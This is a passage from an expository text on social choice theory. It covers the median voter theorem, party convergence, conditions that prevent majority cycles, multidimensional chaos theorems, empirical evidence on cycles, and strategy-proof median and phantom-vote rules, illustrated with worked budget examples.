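With an even number of voters, ties cause a further problem. In another of Elkind and colleagues' examples, two voters rank three options medium, small, large, and two rank them large, medium, small. The strict majorities never form a cycle, but medium ties with large, and large ties with small. If one coin toss picks large over medium and another picks small over large, the group ends up with small, even though all four voters prefer medium to small.

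### Is the median a good choice?

Black's theorem identifies the option that no majority would replace, but it doesn't show that this option is best for the voters as a whole.

The median budget, 30, is best on one common measure, the sum of the voters' losses, where each voter's loss is the distance between the budget and his or her ideal point. Raising the budget from 30 to 31 adds one million to the loss of each of A, B and C and takes one million off the loss of each of D and E, so the total rises. Lowering it to 29 also raises the total. *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (2024) proves more generally that, of two options on the same side of the median, the one nearer the median never has the larger total distance.

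If losses grow with the square of the distance from a voter's ideal point, so that large distances are especially bad, the best budget is the average of the ideal points, which is 33 for the five voters. The total distance is 75 at a budget of 30 and 78 at 33, but the total squared distance is 1,625 at 30 and 1,580 at 33. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), which examines how a blockchain project divides grants by vote, draws the same contrast between the median and the average.

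Both calculations assume that a given distance hurts every voter equally. If each million of distance hurt D and E three times as much as the others, 45 would have a smaller total loss than 30. The majority winner would still be 30, because the rankings would be the same. According to *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), majority voting adds up rankings, while utilitarian welfare adds up amounts of utility that we can compare between people. The paper also describes work by the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, who regards agreement between the two as a mild assumption. The assumption may hold in many cases, but it is an extra one about how strongly people feel.

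Congleton gives several reasons why the median policy may not be efficient even in the economist's weaker sense, that no change could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose raising the budget from 30 to 31 would be worth £10,000 to E and would cost A, B and C £1,000 each. E could pay each of them £2,000, and everyone would gain, including D. A majority vote on the budget alone doesn't allow such a bargain. Congleton also points out that voters may misjudge what a policy will do, in which case the median voter gets what he or she mistakenly wants.

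The median option is also not necessarily fair. Simple majority rule treats voters alike, which is one kind of fairness, but how far E's ideal point lies above 30 doesn't affect the result. A minority at one end of the axis can lose in the same way year after year.

The voting method can also prevent the median option from winning. Calver and colleagues describe 61 voters who fill two seats by each voting for two candidates. Five candidates, A to E, stand in order on the axis, and preferences are single-peaked. C, the centrist, would beat either B or D head-to-head by 41 votes to 20. But B and D win the seats, because C is the first choice of only 21 voters and the second choice of none.

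### Two candidates and the median

The theorem takes the options as given. Why should anybody propose the one in the middle? The usual answer is competition for votes.

The American economist Hotelling (1929) used shops to describe the mechanism nearly two decades before Black's paper. Two sellers offer the same good on a street where buyers live at even intervals, and each buyer pays to carry the good home. If the first seller's position is fixed, the second does best close to the first, on the side with the longer stretch of street. The average buyer's journey is shortest when the shops stand a quarter of the way in from each end, and twice as long when both are at the centre.

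Hotelling thought American parties behaved in the same way, each trying to make "its platform as much like the other's as possible". The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but were moving towards the Republican position. They were unlikely to lose convinced free-traders, who would still prefer them to the Republicans, and could gain voters whose views lay between the two parties' positions.

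In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) turned this into a theory of government. Parties in his model want only the income, prestige and power of office, and they choose policies to win votes. Voters have single-peaked preferences on a scale from 0 to 100. If most voters are near the middle, two parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50.

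Suppose two candidates compete for the votes of the five voters. Each promises a budget, cares only about winning, and has to keep the promise. If one promises 30, the other can tie by also promising 30 but loses with any other promise. If neither promises 30, at least one of them is not winning and could win by switching to 30. So 30 and 30 is the only pair of promises that neither candidate wants to change.

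This gives the candidates a motive to propose the median budget, which Black's theorem alone does not. They don't have to like that budget or care about the voters, and nobody has to hold a vote on every pair of options.

But the argument requires much more than single-peaked preferences. Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, lists fifteen assumptions it depends on and argues that dropping almost any of them is likely to keep the parties' positions apart. One of these assumptions is that parties care only about winning. Miller contrasts such office-seeking parties with ones that care about policy itself and ones that stick to their principles in the hope of converting voters later.

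There must also be only two candidates. Suppose a larger electorate has 100 voters at each of the five ideal points, all with symmetric preferences. If two candidates promise 30 and a third enters promising 40, the newcomer gets the 200 votes from those at 45 and 60. If the other two split the remaining 300 evenly, they get 150 each, and the newcomer has the most votes. *A computational model of spatial politics* (2026) notes that the mere threat of a third party can keep two parties apart.

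Primaries have a similar effect. Grofman describes a model by Anthony McGann in which each party's candidate takes the position of that party's median voter. If voters' ideal points are evenly spaced along the axis, the candidates end up one-quarter and three-quarters of the way along it.

Downs also recognised that voters at the extremes may abstain if the parties become too alike. When most voters are in the middle, parties that move towards the centre gain more votes there than they lose at the extremes. When the electorate is split into two distant camps, they lose more than they gain, so Downs expected them to move apart. Summaries of Downs often mention only his prediction of convergence.

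In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, Wolf and Meir (2026) assume that each voter has a personal cost of voting and votes only if the difference between the candidates outweighs it, so nobody has a reason to vote if the candidates are identical. If ideal points and costs are both uniformly distributed, candidates who want the largest share of the electorate's votes settle a quarter of the way in from each end, where Hotelling thought shops would best serve buyers. Wolf and Meir also find that whether candidates move apart depends on how strongly turnout responds to the difference between them, not on low turnout itself.

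Most of the evidence, at least for the United States, is against convergence. Wolf and Meir cite several studies that find members of Congress away from the median of their constituencies, usually towards the extremes. Grofman's comparison of two senators from the same state is especially strong evidence because both have the same median voter. If both had converged on that voter's position, their voting records would be much alike, but the records of senators from different parties can differ enormously.

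Congleton is more favourable to the median voter model when it is applied to public spending, and reports that it explains federal, state and local budgets well. Single-peaked preferences are also most plausible for spending. Because candidates fail to converge, voters often have to choose between two options on opposite sides of the median. This doesn't contradict Black's theorem, since its proof involves no candidates.

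## What happens when preferences do not fit one line?

Some profiles that fit no axis still have a majority winner, but the winner can depend on how many voters hold each ranking. Suppose two more members join the library council, and both rank medium first, large second and small third, as member 2 does. The profile still fits no axis, but medium now beats small three to two and large four to one. If both newcomers had shared member 3's ranking instead, large would have won.

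Social choice theorists have found other conditions that, like single-peakedness, guarantee a winner however many voters hold each of the permitted rankings.

### Ordering the voters instead of the options

A profile is single-crossing if we can line up the voters so that, for any two options, everyone who prefers one stands to the left of everyone who prefers the other. The preferred option in each pair therefore changes at most once along the line.

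The standard example of single-crossing preferences is voting on an income tax. Suppose everyone pays the same percentage of their income and receives the same cash grant. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% costs each voter a tenth of their income but adds the same amount to every grant. If one voter gains from the change, every poorer voter does too, so we can line up the voters by income. This is true no matter how the size of the grant depends on the tax rate. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015), in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences*, note that economists have also used single-crossing preferences to model voting in trade unions.

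Suppose three voters share the tax revenue equally, and the central government adds £1,000 to each grant if the tax rate reaches 30%. The table gives each voter's income after tax and grant.

| Income before tax | 10% rate | 20% rate | 30% rate | Voter's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | £5,400 | £6,800 | £9,200 | 30, 20, 10 |
| £20,000 | £19,800 | £19,600 | £20,400 | 30, 10, 20 |
| £30,000 | £28,800 | £27,600 | £27,400 | 10, 20, 30 |

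Each rate is one voter's last choice, so this profile is not single-peaked on any axis. Yet pairwise majority votes still rank the rates 30%, 10%, 20%, the same order as the voter with the middle income.

When preferences are single-crossing and the number of voters is odd, the majority's ranking of the options is always the same as the middle voter's. Suppose the voter in the middle of the line prefers x to y. All the voters who prefer y must then be on the same side of the middle voter, because otherwise the preference would change twice along the line. Everyone on the other side agrees with the middle voter, and together they are a majority. The same is true of every pair of options. Single-peakedness doesn't guarantee this, since the majority's ranking can then differ from every voter's.

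Single-peaked profiles can also fail to be single-crossing. This happens with the four voters discussed earlier, who ranked w, x, y and z in ways that no spacing of the options could make symmetric. They made all four possible combinations of choices between x and y and between w and z. If each of those preferences changed only once along a line of voters, at most three combinations could occur. Symmetric preferences on a line are always both single-peaked and single-crossing. Elkind and colleagues also show that a single-crossing profile must be single-peaked if every option is some voter's first choice, a condition the tax example fails because nobody's first choice is 20%.

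### Value restriction

In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen proposed a condition called value restriction, which covers both single-peaked and single-crossing profiles. It requires every set of three options to include one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

Single-peaked preferences meet the condition because nobody ranks the middle option last. If a polluting factory could go at any of three sites along a road, and each resident wants it as far from home as possible, nobody ranks the middle site first. A town might also have to choose between two designs for a new hall and repairing the old one. If some residents prefer either new design to repairs, and the rest prefer repairs to both, nobody ranks repairs second.

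To see why value restriction rules out cycles, suppose majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so some voter must rank the options a, b, c, another must rank them b, c, a, and a third must rank them c, a, b. Each option is then ranked first by one of these voters, second by another, and third by the remaining one, which value restriction forbids. With an odd number of voters and no indifference, the majority's preferences are therefore transitive.

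No weaker condition on the list of permitted rankings gives the same guarantee. Elkind and colleagues show that if a list violates value restriction and voters may hold any ranking on it, then for every odd number of voters, three or more, some assignment of those rankings to voters produces a cycle. A particular profile can violate value restriction without having a cycle, as the enlarged library council does.

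Value restriction doesn't allow many more rankings than a single axis does. With five options, a value-restricted list can contain at most 20 of the 120 possible rankings, compared with 16 for single-peaked preferences. With six options, the limits are 45 and 32 out of 720.

### Branching lines

Gabrielle Demange showed in 1982 that the line of options can also have branches. Suppose a region's residents must choose a site for a hospital, either at the junction where three roads meet or at the far end of one of the roads. These four sites form a tree, meaning that exactly one route connects any two of them. A voter's preferences are single-peaked on the tree if they are single-peaked along every route.

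With an odd number of voters, such a profile always has a Condorcet winner:

1. For each pair of neighbouring sites, draw an arrow to the one that a majority prefers. A tree has no loops, so if we follow the arrows we must eventually stop at a site c that beats all its neighbours.
2. Take any other site d that isn't next to c, and let x be the first site on the route from c to d. A majority prefers c to x.
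3. Each voter in that majority must also prefer x to d. Otherwise x would be a valley between c and d.
4. These voters therefore prefer c to d, so c beats d.

Majority preferences can still cycle among the losing sites. Suppose three residents all rank the junction first, then rank the road ends in the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. All three rankings are single-peaked on the tree, and the junction wins unanimously. If the land at the junction turns out to be unsuitable, none of the remaining sites wins, because majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. Demange proved that every tree with a branch allows cycles of this kind.

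When the options lie on a circle instead of a line, single-peaked preferences no longer guarantee a majority winner. The possible times for a daily event form a circle, for example, and each person may like a time less the further it is from their ideal hour in either direction. Elkind and colleagues report that any pattern of majority victories can then occur, including a cycle with no winner.

### Two issues at once

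Suppose a town has to decide how much to spend on its library and how much on its parks. Each option is a package of two amounts, which we can plot as a point with library spending on the horizontal axis and parks spending on the vertical axis. Three voters, F, G and H, have symmetric preferences, so each prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal point in straight-line distance.

Their ideal points lie on a circle with a radius of 10 million, centred on the package of 30 million for the library and 30 million for parks. Measured anticlockwise from the right, F is at 90 degrees, G at 210 and H at 330. Packages P, Q and R are on the same circle at 110, 230 and 350 degrees. The distances, in millions, are:

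| | P (110°) | Q (230°) | R (350°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (90°) | 3.5 | 18.8 | 15.3 |
| G (210°) | 15.3 | 3.5 | 18.8 |
| H (330°) | 18.8 | 15.3 | 3.5 |

F and G prefer P to R, F and H prefer R to Q, and G and H prefer Q to P. This is a majority cycle, even though the voters' preferences depend only on distance. If we fixed the parks budget, all three would have single-peaked preferences over the library budget, and if we fixed the library budget, they would have single-peaked preferences over the parks budget. Single-peaked preferences on each issue are therefore not enough to prevent cycles over packages.

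Offering more packages wouldn't produce a winner either. No package lies on all three of the straight lines through pairs of ideal points, so every package is off at least one of them. If a package is off the line through G's and H's ideal points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both points, so G and H outvote F in favor of the new package.

In 1967, the American economist Charles Plott worked out the conditions under which a package can be unbeaten. With an odd number of voters whose ideal points all differ, an unbeaten package must be some voter's ideal point, and the other voters must form pairs whose ideal points lie in exactly opposite directions from it. For example, five voters with ideal points at (30, 30), (20, 30), (45, 30), (30, 10) and (30, 35) have an unbeaten package at (30, 30). If the last voter's ideal point moves to (31, 35), every package can be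 beaten. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) describes Plott's condition as highly unlikely to hold in a large national election.

An unbeaten package can be more robust when the number of voters is even. If four voters' ideal points are the corners of a square, the centre is unbeaten, and small changes in those points move the unbeaten package only slightly. But with three issues, four voters whose ideal points do not lie in one plane have no unbeaten package. The political theorists Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved that unbeaten packages exist only in exceptional cases for any odd number of voters with two or more issues, and for any even number with three or more.

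### How far can a sequence of votes wander?

When every package can be beaten by another, a series of majority votes can end far from the centre. Suppose F, G and H start with 30 million for each service and vote at each step between the current package and a new one.

| Package (library, parks) | Distance from F | Distance from G | Distance from H | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (30, 30) | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | starting point |
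| (30, 21) | 19.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | G and H |
| (45, 30) | 18.0 | 24.2 | 8.1 | F and H |
| (15, 47) | 16.6 | 22.9 | 32.3 | F and G |

Each new package wins by two votes to one, but after three votes the town has a package that all three voters like less than the original.

McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that if voters have symmetric preferences and every package loses to some other by majority vote, a series of majority votes can lead from any package to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he extended this to almost any two packages under much weaker assumptions: voters' preferences must be continuous, and no two voters' preferences may coincide in any small region. Schofield had reached related results in 1978, and together these results became known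 as the chaos theorems.

The theorems prove that such a series of votes exists, not that a town will follow it. For that to happen, someone must know the voters' preferences and control which package comes next. The voters must choose the closer package each time without thinking about where the votes are leading. And that person must not let anyone propose (30, 30) again at the end, because it would win unanimously.

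### What keeps outcomes near the centre

Otto Davis, Morris DeGroot and Melvin Hinich extended the idea of the median to several issues in 1972. A straight line on the map is a median line if neither side of it contains more than half the ideal points. With symmetric preferences, a package is unbeaten exactly when it is a median in all directions, meaning that every line through it is a median line. If more than half the voters were strictly on one side of a line through the package, a small step towards them would win. Conversely, if another package beats it, more than half the voters are strictly on the winner's side of some line through the losing package.

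A large electorate whose ideal points are spread symmetrically has a median in all directions, at least approximately. Theorists measure how far an electorate is from having an exact one by the size of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Feld, Grofman and Miller show that the smaller the yolk, the harder outcomes are to control through the agenda, and that moving towards the centre is much easier than moving away from it.

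For F, G and H, the yolk is centred on (30, 30) and has a radius of 5 million. By definition, a winning package can be at most twice this radius, or 10 million, further from the centre than the package it defeats. Moving from (30, 30) to a package of 100 million for each service would therefore take at least ten votes. If the yolk's radius were a tenth as large, it would take at least 99.

Voting on one issue at a time can also prevent wandering. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) examines this approach. The median library budget among F, G and H is 30 million, and the median parks budget is 25 million. If the rules forbid proposals that change both budgets at once, (30, 25) is stable. F and H both prefer (33, 27), but they can't propose it.

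The result depends on how the rules divide up the decision. Suppose the town instead votes first on total spending and then on how much more the library gets than the parks. The medians then give about 30 million to the library and 34 million to parks. Nobody's preferences have changed, so whoever defines the issues has some power over the result.

A third approach is to require more than a simple majority. In 1988 the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved that, under certain conditions, no package can win 64% of the vote against the average of the voters' ideal points. For example, suppose a large electorate's ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle. A straight line through the average point leaves at most five-ninths of the triangle on one side, so no rival can win more than about 56%. With d issues and an even spread over any convex region (one without dents or holes),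 the limit is 1 − (d/(d + 1))^d. This limit rises with the number of issues but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem holds even if ideal points aren't spread exactly evenly, as long as preferences are symmetric and the density of ideal points is concave over a convex region. This density condition rules out separate camps with few voters between them, and F, G and H don't meet it. The average of their ideal points is (30, 30), which loses to (30, 21) with 67% voting for the winner. Three equally large camps around the same three points would have the same problem. A 64% rule also makes it harder to replace a bad status quo.

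### How often do majorities cycle?

Van Deemen's 2014 review, *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. Researchers have since examined far more elections and found very few cycles.

Ranked ballots provide the most direct evidence. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, analysed 1,936 ranked-ballot elections and found only 16 without a Condorcet winner: 2 of 538 in the United States, 14 of 1,070 in Scotland and none of 328 in Australia. They also found no Condorcet winner in about 26% of 22,309 online polls. That figure overstates the frequency of cycles, because a tie can also prevent one option from beating all the others. Ties are much more likely in small polls, and the polls that did have a winner averaged only 33 ballots.

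The two American exceptions were real cycles. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had ranked them the other way around, Arab would have beaten every other candidate. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the narrowest of the three margins was 46 votes.

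Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents rated the parties or presidential candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. They found that a majority cycle prevented a winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in only one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, only five had a cycle.

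Strict single-peakedness can't explain why cycles are rare, since large samples tend to contain almost every possible ranking. Barbaro and Kurella argue that respondents rank centrist parties last less often than the parties on either side, which is enough to prevent most cycles. One dimension was still usually too few to account for the ratings in their data. Barbaro and Kurella needed three underlying factors in about half the elections and two in another third.

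This evidence is consistent with McKelvey's theorem, which covers every possible package. The survey respondents rated at most nine parties or candidates, and a few packages taken from a map full of cycles will often include a clear winner. Legislatures are closer to McKelvey's setting because members can keep proposing amendments.

Claims of cycles in legislatures have not held up well. In *Other cycles debunked* (2009), Mackie disputes a claimed cycle in the House of Representatives' votes on the US Revenue Act of 1932, when the House considered a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax. The political scientist John Blydenburgh had argued that a majority opposed each of the three, but Mackie notes that a majority voted for the excise tax. In *New dimensions* (2009), Mackie reports that Riker, who had once thought cycles common but hard to detect, later accepted that they are quite rare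 unless someone contrives them.

Laboratory committees' decisions are not always stable when a majority winner exists, or unstable when none does. In earlier experiments, groups usually chose the unbeaten option when there was one, and their decisions were nearly as stable when there was none. In Sauermann's (2016) *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, committees with fixed preferences decided repeatedly, and their choices drifted away from the unbeaten option over time. The unbeaten option may therefore be a less reliable prediction for groups that decide repeatedly than for groups that decide once.

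According to Sauermann (2021), in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, the leading preference-based explanation of stability is that voters look ahead to the final outcome. They then avoid any option x if some other option y beats both x and everything x beats. The remaining options form the uncovered set. Sauermann argues that applications of this idea rest on an incomplete model of how people behave.

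Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, distinguish cycles in preferences from cycles in votes. The library council has a cycle in its preferences whether or not it votes. If its rules allow only one vote, between the current budget and a single proposal, the cycle will never appear in its voting records.

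## Can voters gain by misstating their ideal points?

Black's committee finds the median budget by voting on pairs of motions in turn. Asking each member for an ideal point and applying a formula to the answers would be quicker. But nobody can check the answers, so members will lie if lying gets them a better result. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result he or she prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report.

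### Exaggeration under the average

The most obvious formula is the average. If the five voters honestly report their ideal points of 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 million, the budget is 33 million. D, whose ideal point is 45 million, can raise it to 44 million by reporting 100 million. D can see that overstating helps without knowing the other ideal points, as long as D expects the result to fall short of 45 million.

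The other voters have similar opportunities. Each report counts for a fifth of the result and can be anywhere from 0 to 100, so any voter can move the budget across a range of 20 million. C can get exactly 30 by reporting 15, and E can raise the budget to 41 by reporting 100. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton complained that averaging gives "voting power to cranks in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019, *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*).

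If all five voters exaggerate, then A, B and C report 0, D and E report 100, and the budget is 40. No voter can gain by changing their report, because the three who want less are already at 0 and the two who want more are already at 100. The reports show only whether each voter wants more or less than 40.

### Misreports under the median

Under the median, honest reports give 30. C has no reason to lie, since 30 is C's ideal point. The others can misreport in these ways:

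| Voter | False report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or B (wants less than 30) | anything up to 30 | stays at 30 |
| A or B | more than 30 | rises, to 45 at most |
| D or E (wants more than 30) | anything from 30 up | stays at 30 |
| D or E | less than 30 | falls, to 20 at the lowest |

Every false report either changes nothing or moves the budget away from the ideal point of the voter who made it.

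The same holds for other sets of five numbers, because the other four reports limit what any one voter can do. For D, those reports are 10, 20, 30 and 60, so D can move the result anywhere from 20 to 30, but not outside that range. An honest report makes the result the voter's ideal point if that point is within the range, and the nearest end of the range otherwise, which is the best available result for a voter with single-peaked preferences. This is true even if preferences are asymmetric or other voters misstate their ideal points.

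Groups can't gain either. To raise the result above 30, at least one of A, B and C must report more than 30, and that voter would be worse off. To lower it, at least one of C, D and E must report less than 30, and that voter would also be worse off.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that accept every possible combination of voters' preferences, always pick a single winner and allow each of three or more options to win. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets his or her favourite or some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting. People had noticed long before that particular rules could be manipulated. Jean-Charles de Borda, a member of the French Academy of Sciences, devised a method that gives options points according to their rank on each ballot. Grossi recounts that the Academy tried this method but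 gave it up because it was so easy to manipulate. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

The theorem doesn't rule out a solution for single-peaked preferences because it covers only rules that accept every profile. A crucial step in Grossi's proof uses a profile in which some voters rank three options x, y, z, others rank them y, z, x, and others z, x, y. These are the library council's rankings, which don't all fit on one axis. If voters' preferences must all fit on one axis, the proof fails, and it can't be repaired because the median is a counterexample.

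Single-peaked preferences don't make every rule strategy-proof, however. Suppose three voters each vote for a small, medium or large budget. The budget with the most votes wins, and ties go to the smallest. The first voter ranks the budgets small, medium, large; the second ranks them medium, small, large; and the third ranks them large, medium, small. All three rankings are single-peaked, but if everyone votes honestly, there is a three-way tie and small wins. The third voter prefers medium to small, and can get it by voting for medium instead of large.

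Whether voters can gain by misreporting also depends on which ballots are permitted. Suppose member 3 of the library council really ranks the budgets large, medium, small. The profile is now single-peaked and medium is the Condorcet winner. If the council collects full rankings and settles any cycle in favour of the largest budget, member 3 can submit the false ranking large, small, medium. This creates a cycle, and large wins. Elkind and colleagues therefore define strategy-proofness in this setting for voters who must submit rankings that fit a known axis. Collecting only ideal points avoids the problem, because voters cannot submit a ranking that is not single-peaked.

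### Phantom votes

Other rules are strategy-proof for the same reason as the median, such as choosing the lowest report or the second highest. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that are anonymous, efficient and strategy-proof. A rule is anonymous if it doesn't matter who submits which report, and efficient if it never picks an option when there is another that every voter prefers. With n voters, each such rule takes the median of the n reported ideal points and n − 1 fixed numbers, and any choice of fixed numbers works. Theorists call these numbers phantom votes because they act like ballots from voters who aren't there.

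Five voters need four phantoms. If we put these at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the nine numbers in order are 10, 20, 20, 30, 40, 45, 60, 60 and 80. The fifth is 40, so the budget is 40, which is no voter's ideal point. A, B and C want a smaller budget and D and E want a larger one, but each has already reported a number on their preferred side of 40, so none of them can gain by exaggerating.

Other phantoms turn the rule into something quite different:

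| Four phantoms | Result for the five voters | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| two at 0, two at 100 | 30 | ordinary median |
| all at 0 | 10 | lowest report |
| all at 100 | 60 | highest report |
| all at 50 | 50 | 50, unless all voters want more or all want less |

The rule is efficient only if there are fewer phantoms than voters. The voters then supply more than half of the numbers, so the median can't fall outside the range of their ideal points. With six phantoms at 50, the five voters would get 50 even if they all wanted 10.

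A consortium of oil companies used a similar rule from 1954 to set Iran's annual output. Each company requested a level, and the consortium chose the highest level such that companies holding at least 70% of the shares had requested that much or more. Companies with larger shares had more weight, so the rule wasn't anonymous, but a company with single-peaked preferences had no reason to exaggerate.

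With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the phantom rule gives exactly the average if every voter wants either 0 or 100. The budget is 20 if one voter wants 100, 40 if two do, and so on. The rule also gives the same budget, 40, that the five voters reached when they all exaggerated under the average rule. Louis and colleagues prove that, once no group of voters can gain by changing its reports, the average rule always gives the median of the true ideal points and evenly spaced phantoms. A group that would end up at 40 through exaggeration could therefore get there with honest reports by adopting the phantom rule.

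### Rules that use more than ideal points

Moulin assumed that voters report only their ideal points. Elkind and colleagues credit Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (1994) and Weymark's *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011) with showing that if a rule is strategy-proof and every option can win, the result depends only on the ideal points. Asking voters for more information, such as how D compares 30 with 60, would therefore add no such rules beyond the phantom rules.

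Part of the reason is simple. Suppose two of D's possible rankings, both with an ideal point of 45, led to different results while the other reports stayed the same. If both results were below 45, D would prefer the higher one under either ranking, so if D's true ranking produced the lower one, D would gain by submitting the other ranking. The same argument works if both results are above 45, except that D would prefer the lower one. The case with one result on each side of 45 needs a longer proof.

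That proof requires that every option can win. A majority vote between 30 and 60 doesn't meet this condition, because no other budget can win. The vote is strategy-proof, but D's ideal point doesn't determine how D votes. The rule is also inefficient, because it would pick 30 or 60 even if all five voters most wanted 45.

If all voters have symmetric preferences, fewer rankings are possible, so more rules are strategy-proof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On strategy-proofness and symmetric single-peakedness*, show that under the additional rules the outcome can jump as reports change. For example, if the law forbids budgets between 40 and 50, the group can round the median report to the nearer permitted amount. A median voter at 44 then gets 40, the permitted budget they like best. Without symmetry, that voter might prefer 50 and report it as an ideal point.

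### What singles out the ordinary median?

Moulin's theorem lets a group put the phantoms almost anywhere. In *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, Nakada and Yoshimura (2026) derive the ordinary median without assuming strategy-proofness. Ideal points alone don't reveal voters' full rankings, so Nakada and Yoshimura require that a rule never choose one option while leaving out another that a majority would prefer under some rankings consistent with the reports. They also require that changes in the most extreme reports not affect the outcome as long as the middle of the distribution stays the same.

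The ordinary median is the only efficient rule that meets both requirements. The average, 33, and the phantom rule's result, 40, both fail the majority requirement because A, B and C prefer 30. The average also fails the second requirement, since every report affects it. If the majority requirement is weakened and a few other conditions are added, a rule may select a whole range, such as everything from the second-lowest report to the second-highest, which is 20 to 45 for the five voters.

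Nakada and Yoshimura also describe a 2025 paper by Kiguchi and colleagues, in which the median does best on a worst-case measure of voters' total welfare. Strategy-proofness is one of several reasons to use the median, which matters if real voters misstate their ideal points even when they can't gain by it.

### Median and average in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues had groups of five people choose a point on a line under three rules: the simple average of their reports, the average after dropping the highest and lowest, and the median. The theory predicts that dropping the extreme reports will not discourage exaggeration, though people often expect it to. If our five voters exaggerate fully, dropping one 0 and one 100 leaves 0, 0 and 100, for a predicted budget of about 33. The predicted budget is 40 under the simple average and 30 under the median.

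The experiment confirmed this. Subjects exaggerated about equally under both kinds of average and reported more honestly under the median. The more reports a rule dropped, the closer the results came to the median voter's ideal point.

When several budgets share a fixed total, the medians of the voters' proposals may not add up to it. Suppose three voters divide a fixed sum among three projects, and each splits it equally between a different pair. The median for every project is half the money, so the medians add up to one and a half times the sum available. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that when the answers to questions constrain one another in this sort of way, no strategy-proof rule can accept all possible reports, always give consistent answers, treat voters alike and be even-handed between any two values.

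Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, tested a rule that scales the median vote for each project up or down until the total fits the budget. Their 120 subjects, in fixed groups of five, divided 100 units among three projects. Each subject was given an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's decision came to it. Half the groups used the average and half used the scaled median. Subjects voted for five rounds without knowing one another's ideal divisions, then for three rounds knowing them.

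| | Average | Scaled median |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that were exactly honest | 6% | 19% |
| Group decisions identical to the honest result | 0% | 14% |
| Average payoff per round | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Under the average rule, subjects soon learned to exaggerate. In the rounds without information about others, honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth. Surprisingly few votes were honest under the scaled median, but 60% were best responses to honest voting by everyone else. This suggests that many subjects lied when they thought it would make no difference. Some said afterwards that they were trying to irritate the others. According to Puppe and Rollmann, a 2014 doctoral thesis by Block found similar behaviour with the ordinary median on a single line.

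Such lies don't affect the result as long as the reported point is on the same side of the median as the voter's ideal point. If D reports 100 instead of 45, the budget is still 30. But if all five voters report 0, the budget is 0 and no single voter can change it, even though they would all prefer 10. Strategy-proofness guarantees that a voter never does worse by reporting honestly than by lying, but it doesn't rule out bad results when voters misreport.

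Scaling also prevents the rule from being strictly strategy-proof. In one of the experiment's cases, a voter whose ideal division was 20, 20 and 60 would get 12.5, 12.5 and 75 if everyone reported honestly. By reporting 35, 35 and 30, that voter could have obtained exactly 20, 20 and 60. None of the subjects in this position discovered this strategy.

### Honest voting between two options

When a single final vote decides between two options, voting for the one you prefer is the best strategy, even without single-peaked preferences. Your vote matters only if the other votes haven't settled the outcome, and then voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Grossi shows that with two options and an odd number of voters, simple majority is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and is strategy-proof.

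This changes if another vote follows. If the library council, with its original rankings, votes on small against medium and then on the winner against large, honest voting leads to large, member 1's last choice. If member 1 instead votes for medium in the first round, medium wins that round and then beats large.

The same thing can happen with single-peaked preferences. Suppose the five voters choose between 20 and 30, and then between the winner and 45. Honest voting gives 30, the Condorcet winner. But if C prefers 45 to 20, D can gain by voting for 20 in the first round. A, B and D then give 20 a majority, and in the second round C, D and E choose 45, D's ideal point.

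A and B can stop this if they anticipate it. Voting for 20 in the first round effectively helps 45 win, and they both like 45 less than 30, so they should join C in voting for 30. The median budget wins if everyone votes honestly or if everyone looks ahead, but it can lose if only some voters look ahead. A voter who must accept or reject a single proposal faces a similar calculation if rejecting it might lead to a better one.

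## How does a voter choose between the status quo and a proposal?

When a vote is final, voters only have to compare the proposal with what happens if it fails. Romer and Rosenthal assume that people vote yes if they like the proposal at least as much as the status quo, and no otherwise. An indifferent voter therefore votes yes, a convention that Romer and Rosenthal call arbitrary and unimportant.

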